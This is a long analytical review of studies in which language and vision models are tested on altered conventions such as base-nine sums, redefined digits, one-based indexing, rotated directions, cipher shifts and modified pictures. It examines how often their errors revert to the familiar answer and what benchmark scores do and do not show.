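Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a benchmark called LLMBar to test models as judges of instruction following. Each of its 419 items pairs an instruction with two answers, only one of which follows it. In 319 of the items, the adversarial set, the wrong answer tends to look better on the surface, for instance through a more polished tone or neater format. To find hard items, they collected eight verdicts on each candidate from ChatGPT-based judges and discarded candidates on which most verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the rest by hand. Expert annotators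 agreed on 94% of the items.

A tidy base-ten addition presented as base nine would be a hard case of this kind. Each step is correct in base ten, the layout is what a reader expects, and the only fault is that the solution doesn't use base nine as instructed.

GPT-4 chose the right answer on 93.5% of LLMBar's ordinary items and 73.1% of its adversarial ones (guessing would score 50%). Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and Falcon did worse than guessing on the adversarial items. Adding a short list of general rules to the prompt, such as putting faithful execution of the task first, raised GPT-4's adversarial score to 80.8%. Asking it to explain its reasoning as well lowered the score to 76.6%.

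GPT-4 did slightly better, at 82.6%, when it first wrote its own answer and used that as a reference. This technique would be risky on base-nine sums, because GPT-4 got more than 60% of the two-digit ones wrong when given no examples. A judge whose own answer to 27 + 62 was 89 might choose the wrong solution. The LLMBar scores measure instruction following in general, so they give only a rough idea of how often a judge would make this mistake on altered arithmetic. Checking for an exact match with the correct number avoids the problem.

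### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have continued to use number bases to test altered conditions. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses a dataset that pairs an ordinary base-ten calculation with one in another base, including 8, 9, 11 and 16. One example is 14 + 57 in base eight, which is 73, while the familiar answer is 71. Another is EC + DD in base sixteen, which is 1C9 and has no familiar answer. Researchers can measure accuracy on both kinds of problem, but they would have to leave out the second kind to calculate an intrusion share.

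The most detailed recent figures are for base 7. Liu and colleagues, whose one-digit sums appear in the previous section, tested eight open reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Four were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, two were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. None is among the strongest systems of 2026. Each model added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of operation, base and length.

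Their base-seven prompt gives more help than the 2023 prompt. It lists the digits 0 to 6 and adds the rule that a column carries 1 when its total reaches 7, which is the carrying step of the general column method with the base filled in. This help makes it harder to attribute failures to a missed instruction, but it also makes successes weaker evidence that a model would have found the method itself.

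In base-ten addition, every model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts, at all ten lengths. Results in base seven were less uniform. On three-digit base-seven sums, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 8% on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If the numbers were random and Liu and colleagues did not filter them, about 14% of these sums have no carry, and a model that added in base ten would get all of those right. The 8% score is four problems out of 50, so the first attempts alone are no evidence that this model could add in base seven.

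With repeated attempts, the model solved nearly all the problems, whereas always adding in base ten would have solved only the sums without a carry. The increase is about what luck would produce if each attempt had an 8% chance of success on every problem, since 32 attempts would then solve about 93% of them. The model apparently had some way of reaching base-seven answers but used it successfully only a small part of the time.

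Multiplication in base seven was much harder. After 32 attempts, an average of 40% of problems remained unsolved, and in 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, more than half did. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 14% of six-digit products on the first attempt and 84% within 32. If it had had the same 14% chance on every product at each attempt, it would have solved 99%, so some products must have been far harder for it than others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved a product of seven or more digits.

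Some of these failures may be unfinished answers. Liu and colleagues limited each attempt to 10,240 tokens, the small chunks of text a model writes in. Attempts at base-seven multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-ten addition. In at least one combination of model, base, operation and length, the average equaled the limit, so essentially every attempt reached it. When a response had no final answer in the requested format, the base-seven grader used the last string of digits in the text. For a model that converts to decimal and back, that string could be an intermediate decimal total. A count of familiar answers would have to exclude these cases.

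Liu and colleagues measured correctness but did not sort the wrong answers by type. They did not test base nine or base eleven, so their scores are not a direct update of GPT-4's 38.6%. Their results make it doubtful that one attempt per sum, the method used in 2023, can distinguish a model that cannot add in an unusual base from one that can, but unreliably.

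## Redefined digits and operators

Besides changing the base of a sum, researchers can let + stand for multiplication, exchange two digits, or write the digits as letters or words. *MatheMagic*, the October 2025 benchmark of altered arithmetic, uses several changes of this kind. It also reports how many answers follow standard arithmetic, a count missing from the 2023 base tests.

### Nine changes to ordinary calculations

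*MatheMagic* starts from calculations such as 15 + 4 = 19, taken from the worked solutions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. It uses these because models have probably seen them many times, so a model relying on memory would give the standard answer. A program applies one of nine changes to each calculation. The table shows what the changes do to 123 + 10, which is ordinarily 133.

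| Change | Effect | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator swap | + means × | 1230 |
| Digit swap | 1 and 2 trade places in the numbers and the result | 133 |
| Digit reversal | The numbers and the result run backwards | 223 |
| Digit rotation | The last digit of each number and of the result moves to the front | 331 |
| Added constant | The result goes up by 5 | 138 |
| Negation | The result changes sign | −133 |
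| Modular arithmetic | Only the remainder after division by 11 counts | 1 |
| Trigonometric substitution | cos 60° takes the place of the first number | 10.5 |
| Base change | The result appears in base eight | 205 |

In the digit-reversal task, the correct answer to 123 + 10 is 223. The model has to read 123 as 321 and 10 as 01, or 1, add them to get 322, and reverse the total. The standard answer, 133, counts as a "reversion error", the benchmark's name for an intrusion error. Any other wrong answer is a novel error, such as the 322 a model would give if it failed to reverse the total. If the grader can't find an answer in the required format, it records a format error.

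The same rule has no effect on 27 + 62. The reversed numbers are 72 and 26, their sum is 98, and 98 reversed is 89. Reversal only reorders the columns, so it can't change the sum of two equally long numbers unless a column carries or a number ends in zero. The digit swap in the table also leaves the standard answer unchanged. *MatheMagic* keeps such items, which explains its 20% baseline for standard arithmetic.

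Some of the rules are also less clear than the table suggests. In the table, the digit swap applies to the result as well as the inputs. But a sample prompt in the paper's appendix, which swaps 1 and 7, gives 210 as the answer to 10 × 3. This is 70 × 3 with no swap in the result. Swapping the result's digits too, as in the table, would give 270.

Unlike the task that Wu and colleagues set, the base change leaves the inputs in base ten and converts only the result. If the new base were nine, the correct answer to 27 + 62 would be 108, which is wrong in their test. Every prompt tells the model to answer "using decimal numbers only". The developers may have meant to rule out fractions, but a model that took the phrase to mean base ten would leave the result unconverted, and the grader would record a reversion.

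### Stated and inferred rules

The developers generated five test sets of 405 items each, with a different random seed for each set. They ran every model in two settings. In the deductive setting, the prompt states the rule in a sentence, such as that the digits 2 and 8 were exchanged. In the inductive setting, the model has to infer the rule from up to 512 solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five sets. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and the number after the name is the size in billions of parameters.

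| Model | Inferred, 0 examples | Inferred, 8 | Inferred, 64 | Inferred, 512 | Stated, 0 examples | Stated, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 43.1 | 39.7 |

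With no rule and no examples, three very different models all scored 19.8%, the score standard arithmetic would get. The models were told that notation had changed but not how, so the standard answer was as good a guess as any. The benchmark counts these answers as reversions, but they aren't evidence that a model ignored an instruction.

GPT-5 did as well with a one-sentence rule alone (83.7%) as with 64 examples and no rule (83.3%), and Qwen2.5 72B did far better with the rule alone (81.7%) than with 512 examples (51.1%). With both the rule and examples, GPT-5 reached 96.4%. A model that fully understood a rule would gain little from examples, so some of GPT-5's mistakes with the rule alone may have come from ambiguous rules, such as the digit swap, that examples would clarify.

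All these figures include the items on which the standard answer is correct. If GPT-5 got all of those right, its 87.2% overall means it scored 84% on the rest. The same adjustment lowers Qwen2.5 72B's score from 51.1% to 39%.

### Fewer standard answers, more mistakes of other kinds

*MatheMagic* classifies the answers Qwen2.5 72B gave when it had to infer the rule from zero, eight or 512 examples. For most rules, correct answers and novel errors became more common as the number of examples grew, while reversions became less common. Both the intrusion rate and the intrusion share therefore fell, although the model still got about half of all items wrong with 512 examples.

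The paper interprets this as a move from ignoring the new rule to trying to apply it. That is plausible, but novel errors can be half-applied rules like the 322 above, ordinary slips, or correct applications of a wrong rule that the model guessed from the examples. The shift is therefore good evidence that the examples made the model rely less on standard answers, but weaker evidence that the model was close to the correct rule.

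Reversions remained common for digit swaps and digit reversal even after 512 examples. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of overcoming learned patterns. Reversal also often leaves the standard answer unchanged, so some of the examples are identical to ordinary sums, which may contribute by making the change harder to notice.

Qwen2.5 72B did best on simple changes, such as adding a constant or flipping the sign, but struggled to convert the result to another base. A model can handle all of these changes by running a stored base-ten routine and adding one step at the end, so success on them is not evidence of a parameterized procedure. A later section describes a circuit inside a model that learns a shifted rule from examples.

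Smaller models kept giving standard answers even with many examples. Qwen2.5 32B gave fewer, but still more than coincidence would explain. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gave standard answers most often with 32 examples, probably because the grader could read more of its answers. Format errors fell from 64.0% of its answers with no examples to 22.4% with 32, so the apparent rise in reversions may be a side effect of better formatting.

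Extra training in ordinary mathematics may make the problem worse. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while Alibaba's math-adapted version scored 20.4%, close to what standard arithmetic would score. This suggests, but does not establish, that the adapted model was using standard arithmetic.

### When rotating the digits changes nothing

Rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52, and rotating a one-digit number never changes it, so many items under this rule keep their standard answer. Qwen2.5 72B scored well on rotation with no examples, and its accuracy stayed the same as the number of examples rose to 512. The paper concludes that the model never learned the rule and kept giving the standard answer, which often happened to be correct.

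Accuracy on this rule fell when the prompt stated it. The paper suggests that stating a new rule biases a model toward a different answer, even where the rule leaves the answer unchanged. A simpler possibility is that the model made mistakes while rotating the digits. For 15 + 4 with a rotation of one place, it has to turn 15 into 51, leave 4 alone, add them to get 55, and rotate that too. On items that rotation doesn't affect, a model that skips these steps can't make mistakes in them, so the test rewards ignoring the rule.

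### Training on altered rules

The developers also tested whether training could teach a model to infer new rules in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, continuing its training on 2,500 sets of eight solved examples for each rule. They then compared its accuracy on inferred rules with the original model's.

When the developers trained the model on all nine rules, its accuracy on the training items rose by as much as 60.6 percentage points, for trigonometric substitution. On new items, accuracy rose by 55.1 points on negation, but the other gains were much smaller, and accuracy fell by 21.4 points on digit swaps and 14.3 points on rotations. Training on a single rule made the model worse at the other eight. When the developers trained it on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, it gained 31.3 points on negation and 0.4 on modular arithmetic, and lost 25.5 on digit swaps.

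Negation may be the exception because it only requires a minus sign in front of the standard answer. For the other rules, training seems to have taught particular patterns rather than a method for working out a new rule. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and one training recipe, so a larger model or different training might generalise better. It also concerns inferring rules, and the developers did not test whether training would help a model apply rules stated in the prompt.

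### Digits written as letters and words

Researchers can count familiar answers only if the altered question also has an answer under the usual rules. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a dataset of such questions, GSM8k+, which keeps the word problems of GSM8K but redefines the four arithmetic operators in each one. The prompt includes the new definitions. For example, a + b may mean a + b − 2, so 15 + 4 equals 17. The original problems have published answers, so a script could count how many of a model's wrong answers match them.

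The main symbolic test in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, a notation with no ordinary reading. The prompt lists the sum of every pair of letters, explains how to carry, and gives two solved examples. For instance, 27 + 62 is written ay + ea. The right-hand column is y + a, which is c in the list, and the left-hand column is a + e, which is r, so the answer is rc, or 89. The base is still ten and carrying works the same way, so only the single-digit sums look different.

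| Model | Ordinary digits (%) | Letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2 | 56.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching patterns rather than by following rules. The errors behind this conclusion can't be intrusion errors, because ay + ea has no other answer that a model could have learned. The numbers also had up to 20 digits. A model that added column by column and got each column right 87% of the time would score only about 7% on a sum with 19 columns, so the low scores don't rule out a general method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that current models lack the rule altogether.

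A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing for intrusions. Yan and colleagues used a "shift cipher", which replaces digits with other digits instead of letters. If each digit is written as the next one up, with 9 written as 0, the sum 27 + 62 appears as 38 + 73, and its answer, 89, appears as 90. A model that read the digits in the usual way would answer 111. On numbers of one to three digits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.1% with ordinary digits, 55.4% with letters and 1.3% with the cipher. Another table in the paper gives only 29% for letters at these lengths, but the fall to 1.3% is large in either case. On longer numbers, the model scored zero with the cipher.

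The letters and the cipher should be about equally hard for a model that looks up each pair of symbols, so the gap between them probably comes from the digits' usual meanings. The cipher result is therefore good evidence of interference. Yan and colleagues checked the written solutions for wrong column sums and wrong carries, but they did not report how many final answers were the ordinary sum, so the intrusion share is unknown.

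Their training experiments had the same narrow effect as those in *MatheMagic*. After fine-tuning on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97.2% on ordinary sums and 0% on letter sums. After fine-tuning on letter sums, it scored 30.7% on letter sums and 0% on ordinary ones. The 0% on ordinary sums doesn't prove that the model had forgotten how to add, because it would also score zero if it answered them in letters.

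*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced the digits and operators with words that together form a sentence. One prompt assigns "what" to 3, "is" to 4, "France" to the plus sign, and so on, so that 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, but the familiar answer is "Paris".

The experiment used five sums at each of five levels of meaning, from nonsense strings to questions that expect a one-word answer, and gave each prompt to each model ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% with nonsense strings to 40% with one-word questions, but it always attempted the sum rather than answering the question. Only the two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, ever answered the question. On the one-word questions, o1 did so in three of 50 attempts and R1 in five.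 Across all four models, 69 of the 200 attempts at that level failed, and eight of those failures were answers to the question, an intrusion share of about 12%. Most failures were therefore wrong sums, which meaningful words made more common without supplying a ready answer.

Each level has only five sentences, so one awkward sentence could move a score by 20 points. The published table also gives R1 and GPT-4o identical accuracies at four of the five levels, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be a mistake. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may draw models towards the misleading sentence. Their results give this limited support, since o1 was the most accurate model, or tied for most accurate, at every level.

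### Model size and a redefined π

If familiar answers come from what a model absorbed in training, larger models might give them more often, since they have usually absorbed more. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the eleven winning tasks, Redefine, has 1,244 questions about symbols and words with new meanings. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. The model's choice is the answer it gives the higher probability.

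With only two options, every wrong answer is the familiar one, so the error rate is also the intrusion rate. A model that guessed would have an intrusion rate of 50%, so only accuracy below 50% is clear evidence of a pull towards the usual meaning. In every series of models, the smallest model's accuracy was above 50%, and the largest model was less accurate than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model's accuracy was 50% or lower.

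McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. The smallest models may score well partly by accident. The digit 4 appears in the prompt and 3 doesn't, so a small model could choose 4 by copying, without using the new definition. A model also has to know that π begins with 3 before that fact can mislead it, so some of the decline may reflect growing knowledge rather than a weaker ability to follow instructions.

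Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then recovered. Redefine was one of four on which it kept falling. Another Redefine item tells the model to treat 998 + 109 as text and asks for the first digit. The correct answer is 9, but the familiar answer is 1, because the sum is 1107.

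With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy on Redefine stayed roughly level across model sizes instead of declining. The example also helped the largest model, much as examples helped GPT-4 in base nine. Adding the reasoning to the example raised the largest model's accuracy by about 6 points, but smaller models did worse than with the plain example.

GPT-4 also had this problem despite its size. In Memo Trap, another task from the contest, the model has to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the unusual ending less than half the time, and less often than any GPT-3 model.

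The Qwen2.5 results in *MatheMagic* show the opposite trend. When the models were given the rule and no examples, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 8.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 43.1% at 1.5 billion, 63.5% at 7 billion and 81.7% at 72 billion. When they had to infer the rule from 512 examples, the trend was less regular, and the 32-billion-parameter model (57.6%) beat the largest one (51.1%). The Qwen2.5 models had further training in following instructions and wrote out their steps before answering. Most of the models in the contest had only pretraining, and on Redefine they chose between two options without writing anything first. Either difference could explain the reversal.

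## Program indexing, directions, drawings and pictures

Arithmetic suits this research because the familiar answer is a single number that a script can calculate. Wu and colleagues also altered programming, compass directions, drawing, music, logic and two games, and other researchers altered ciphers and photographs. Some of these tasks have an equally definite familiar answer, but in others a wrong answer doesn't show whether the error came from the familiar version of the task.

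### Lists that start at one

The programming language Python numbers the items of a sequence from zero. The program `print("qrstu"[4])` prints the letter at position 4, which is "u" because the five letters are numbered 0 to 4. In a language that starts at one, position 4 would hold "t".

Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language that matches Python except that lists, tuples (fixed lists) and strings of text are indexed from one, as in MATLAB and R. The prompt explains the rule and gives several examples. One program in the prompt adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on of a list. For the list 4, 0, 6, 7, those positions hold 0 and 7 in Python, so the total is 0. In ThonPy they hold 4 and 6, so the total is 10.

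The researchers took programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and asked the models what each program would print. They scored only the 113 test cases on which the two languages give different outputs. With chain of thought, GPT-4 got 73.5% right under Python's rule and 24.8% under ThonPy's. GPT-4 scored 90.9% on the comprehension check, which used one-line programs like the one above.

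GPT-4 could therefore usually apply the new rule once. A longer program needs the rule many times, so errors can accumulate as they do in longer sums. If GPT-4 applied the rule correctly 90.9% of the time and otherwise ran programs as well as it ran Python, about eleven uses per test case would lower its accuracy to 24.8%. A program that loops through a list can easily need that many, so GPT-4 could still be using a general method with unreliable steps.

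The familiar answer is easy to obtain here by running the program in ordinary Python, but Wu and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often models gave that answer. Counting exact matches with the Python output would also miss some intrusions, because a model that applies Python's indexing rule to one item and ThonPy's to the next may give an output that is wrong in both languages.

On 53 programming problems whose usual solution fails in ThonPy, GPT-4 passed the tests on 82.5% of attempts in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. An ordinary Python solution would fail the ThonPy tests, but so would any other faulty program.

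Later work gives models the rules of a language in formal notation and then changes them. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested a broad set of leading and open models. Several benefited from the formal rules when the language behaved normally, but performance fell sharply when the rules changed. Performance also fell on long runs, so changed rules are not the only source of difficulty. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses two tests that could separate these difficulties. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so the usual reading gives a wrong answer. The other replaces operators and keywords with new symbols that have no usual reading. If a model does worse on the first test than on the second, the familiar meanings are probably interfering, as they did for Qwen2.5 7B with shifted digits.

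### Swapped function names

A Python program can also exchange the names of two built-in functions. After the statement `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns an object's length and `len` displays the object. To display the length of x, the program must then call `len(print(x))`. The familiar version, `print(len(x))`, would display x and then stop with an error.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and placed a swap of this kind before each. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to continuing with the original code and with a version that exchanged the two names. Every model they tested in this way, including the GPT-3 series, gave the original code the higher probability every time. Among the GPT-3 models, this bias grew stronger with size.

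Accuracy here was zero. As with the two-option questions about a redefined π, only accuracy below 50% is clear evidence of a preference for the familiar answer.

The cause of that preference is less clear. The wrong option was real code from public repositories, which the models may have seen in training, while the right option was an edited copy that probably appeared nowhere else. A model could prefer the original because it had memorised that text rather than because it had misunderstood the swap.

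Chat models also did poorly, although they saw both versions in one message and had to pick the correct one. Anthropic's two models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%. The result is therefore less likely to be a side effect of measuring text probabilities, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not separately check whether the models understood the swap.

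### Compass directions

Wu and colleagues also asked models to place three objects in a room. A typical prompt puts a microwave on the south side, a fridge on the west side and a coffee machine on the north side, then defines each direction as a pair of coordinates. In the default version, north is (0, −1) and south is (0, 1), because most image software measures vertical position down from the top of the image. The variants swap two opposite directions, rotate all four, or shuffle them.

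The table gives the percentage of rooms correct with chain of thought, out of 100 rooms per condition. A room counts as correct only if all three objects are in the right places, and guessing would get about 17% of rooms right.

| Directions | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, objects | PaLM-2, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98 | 99.0 | 84 |
| North and south swapped | 71 | 85.3 | 95 |
| East and west swapped | 23 | 57.0 | 80 |
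| Rotated 90° | 24 | 49.7 | 38 |
| Rotated 180° | 9 | 36.0 | 91 |
| Rotated 270° | 13 | 46.3 | 38 |
| Shuffled | 13 | 46.0 | 54 |

GPT-4 did best on the variant that swaps north and south, and PaLM-2 did better on it than on the default. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software measures height upwards, which is the same as this swap. A model may therefore be familiar with both conventions.

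The comprehension check is weak evidence here. Models had to write down the coordinates of the four directions, which the prompt had just stated, so they could pass by copying. GPT-4 scored 100% on it in every condition.

The scores for single objects limit how many errors can be familiar answers. When the directions turn by 180°, the familiar layout puts every object on the wrong side, yet GPT-4 placed 108 of the 300 objects correctly. The nine correct rooms account for 27 of them, which leaves 81 in the other 91 rooms. A wrong room can contain at most two correctly placed objects, so at least 41 of the wrong rooms had one or more. Those rooms can't be the familiar layout, so at most 50 could be. The intrusion share was therefore no higher than about 55%, and GPT-4 must often have changed some directions and not others.

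### Drawings that should be upside down

For the drawing task, Wu and colleagues chose 100 things that have emoji, such as a house, a penguin and a cake, and asked each model to write a program to draw each one. In the variants, the program had to draw it flipped upside down, or rotated by 90° or 180°. The prompt forbade ready-made functions such as `rotate`, so the model had to work out the new positions itself. The researchers undid the flip or rotation, and four people judged whether each drawing showed the object.

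The judges also decided whether each object had a natural upright position, as a house does. If it did, the drawing had to be the right way up to count as correct. The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores with chain of thought.

| Objects | Normal | Flipped | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a natural upright position | 93.1 | 44.0 | 21.3 | 41.2 |
| Without one | 76.2 | 58.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 |

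The familiar answer is an ordinary, unturned drawing. This is wrong for a house, which ends up on its side or upside down when the researchers turn the picture back, but still acceptable for an object with no natural upright position. Similarly, ignoring a base-nine instruction gives the right answer only when the sum has no carry.

GPT-4's scores for objects with an upright position fell by 49 to 72 points, while its scores for the others fell by 6 to 18. If the only problem had been working out unusual positions, both groups should have fallen by similar amounts. The smaller fall roughly measures how much harder the variant was to draw, and the rest of the larger fall came from orientation. Not all of the difference is intrusion, because a drawing turned the wrong way would fail the same way as an unturned one, particularly at 90°.

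The drawings support this interpretation. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 often left objects unturned, such as a house and a penguin. The prompt also asked for a line at the top of the picture as a comprehension check. In these examples GPT-4 understood the instruction but applied it only to the simpler shape, moving the line correctly and leaving the object as it was.

Some errors lowered accuracy without being familiar answers. GPT-4 turned its unicorn and cake, but the drawings were simpler or worse than the normal versions. The share of GPT-3.5's programs that ran fell from 99% to between 62% and 75%. Wu and colleagues did not count each type of error.

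### Chess, SET, music and logic

Wu and colleagues found lower accuracy on their remaining tasks as well. The table gives GPT-4's scores with chain of thought, in percent.

| Task | Changed condition | Default | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a group of cards in SET | Opposite rule for one attribute | 100 | 61 | 96 |
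| Give finger positions for a guitar chord | Lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Name a note in a famous melody | Key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Find the main verb and subject | English with another word order | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
| Draw a logical conclusion | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4's low chess score is poor evidence of intrusion from the ordinary rules. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only in the variant, so the right answer under one set of rules was always wrong under the other. GPT-4 scored 87.8% under the ordinary rules, so if it had kept applying them, it would have scored about 12% on the variant. It scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could have been guessing, or using the old rules on some openings and the new rules on others. Because the only answers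 are yes and no, its mistakes don't show which.

In SET, each card has a number, colour, shape and shading. Three cards form a group if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. The variant requires exactly two of the three cards to have the same number. Suppose the first card shows two open green ovals and the second shows one solid green diamond. The ordinary rule calls for three striped green squiggles, while the variant calls for one or two. The ordinary rule determines a single card, but the design does not guarantee that this card is among the twelve on the table. A model that applied the ordinary rule might not find its card and choose another, so a wrong choice is hard to interpret.

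Guitar chords would be easier to grade. In standard tuning, a guitarist can play E minor by pressing two strings at the second fret and leaving the other four open. If the lowest string is tuned to D instead of E, the same fingering adds a D, which does not belong to the chord. A script could count how often a model gives the standard fingering for the retuned guitar. But GPT-4 was right only 42.5% of the time in standard tuning, so many of its errors would be unrelated to the retuning.

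In the logic task, the familiar answer comes from general knowledge. If all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants, but a model that relies on what it knows about corgis will reject the conclusion. Wu and colleagues tested for this reliance in a separate analysis of 1,204 problems, most of them consistent with common sense. The models were more often correct when their own judgment of whether the conclusion was true matched the right answer. This is better evidence of reliance on general knowledge than the drop in accuracy, because it links the errors to a particular wrong strategy.

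### Ciphers and likely text

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The most common version in online text is rot-13, a 13-place shift that people use in forums to hide spoilers. Decoding follows the same procedure for any shift, just as column addition follows the same procedure for any base.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 alphabet shifts, with 100 English sentences per shift. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the others, including 2% on a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in a large sample of web text. The difficulty of the task can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on a shift of 2 than on shifts of 1 and 3, so the model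 probably doesn't use a single procedure that takes the shift as an input, at least when it answers immediately.

Judging by the printed examples, GPT-4's errors did not come from using a common shift in place of the correct one. One sentence, shifted by 8 places, begins with "Jcb", which stands for "But". The common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would decode it as "Iba", "Gzy" and "Wpo", but GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." The correct sentence was "But this time, there may also be another reason." In a second example, with a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded some words correctly but wrote "cake" instead of "come".

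The study explains such answers with Bayes' rule. The best answer for a given input maximises P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor should determine the answer, because only one sentence matches the coded text. If a model's letter mapping is uncertain, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the one most common in ordinary writing. GPT-4 showed the same tendency on rot-13, with accuracy falling from 51% on likely sentences to 13% on unlikely ones.

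Cipher errors are familiar because they are likely English, but unlike 89, they are not what the usual task would produce from the same input. If the other errors resemble these two, a count of intrusion errors would be near zero, even though GPT-4's skill was almost entirely confined to three shifts. A low share of intrusion errors is therefore no evidence that a model has a general procedure.

Pig Latin is a closer parallel to base nine. Its rule moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "times" becomes "imestay". Versions of the game differ in the ending for words that begin with a vowel, and the prompts named the version and gave an example. In the "-yay" version, "in" should become "inyay", but GPT-4 wrote "inay" in the printed example. It also wrote "inay" when the ending was "-hay" or "-say". It gave "art" the correct ending in those two versions, but wrote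 "artay" in the "-yay" version. "Inay" and "artay" are correct in a more common version, so these are intrusions in single words of the answer. The rest of the sentence may also have contributed to the errors, since "-ay" is the right ending for every word in it that begins with a consonant.

The cipher results depend on the model answering without intermediate steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero on most shifts to an average of 32% when the prompt led it through the message one letter at a time. GPT-4 evidently had some ability to use an arbitrary shift, although it still got most sentences wrong.

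### Counting in altered pictures

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with pictures, on models that accept images as well as text. They altered well-known objects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell breaks the pattern.

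They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered versions and 2.12% on those showing animals with an extra leg.

Vo and colleagues also counted the familiar answers, which most studies do not. These made up 75.70% of all answers (the intrusion rate). Since 82.95% of answers were wrong, familiar answers made up about 91% of the wrong ones (the intrusion share). The share is approximate because the accuracy average includes some unaltered illusions. Without them, it would be about 87%.

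The grids need separate treatment because the misleading answer came from the picture itself, not from anything the models had learned about grids. The researchers invented the pattern in the surrounding cells, and 56.02% of the wrong counts matched it.

Most alterations change a count by one, so, as in base nine, a mistake is more likely to match the familiar answer by accident. A model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog will answer four without using any knowledge of dogs. If every miscount were off by one, equally often in either direction, about half would match the familiar count. The observed share is much higher, but half may be too low a baseline, because overlapping legs are probably easier to miss than to count twice.

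A better test keeps the count the same and removes the cues that identify the object. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reduced familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which ordinary miscounting would not explain. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing parts, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available in the models even though their answers did not reflect it.

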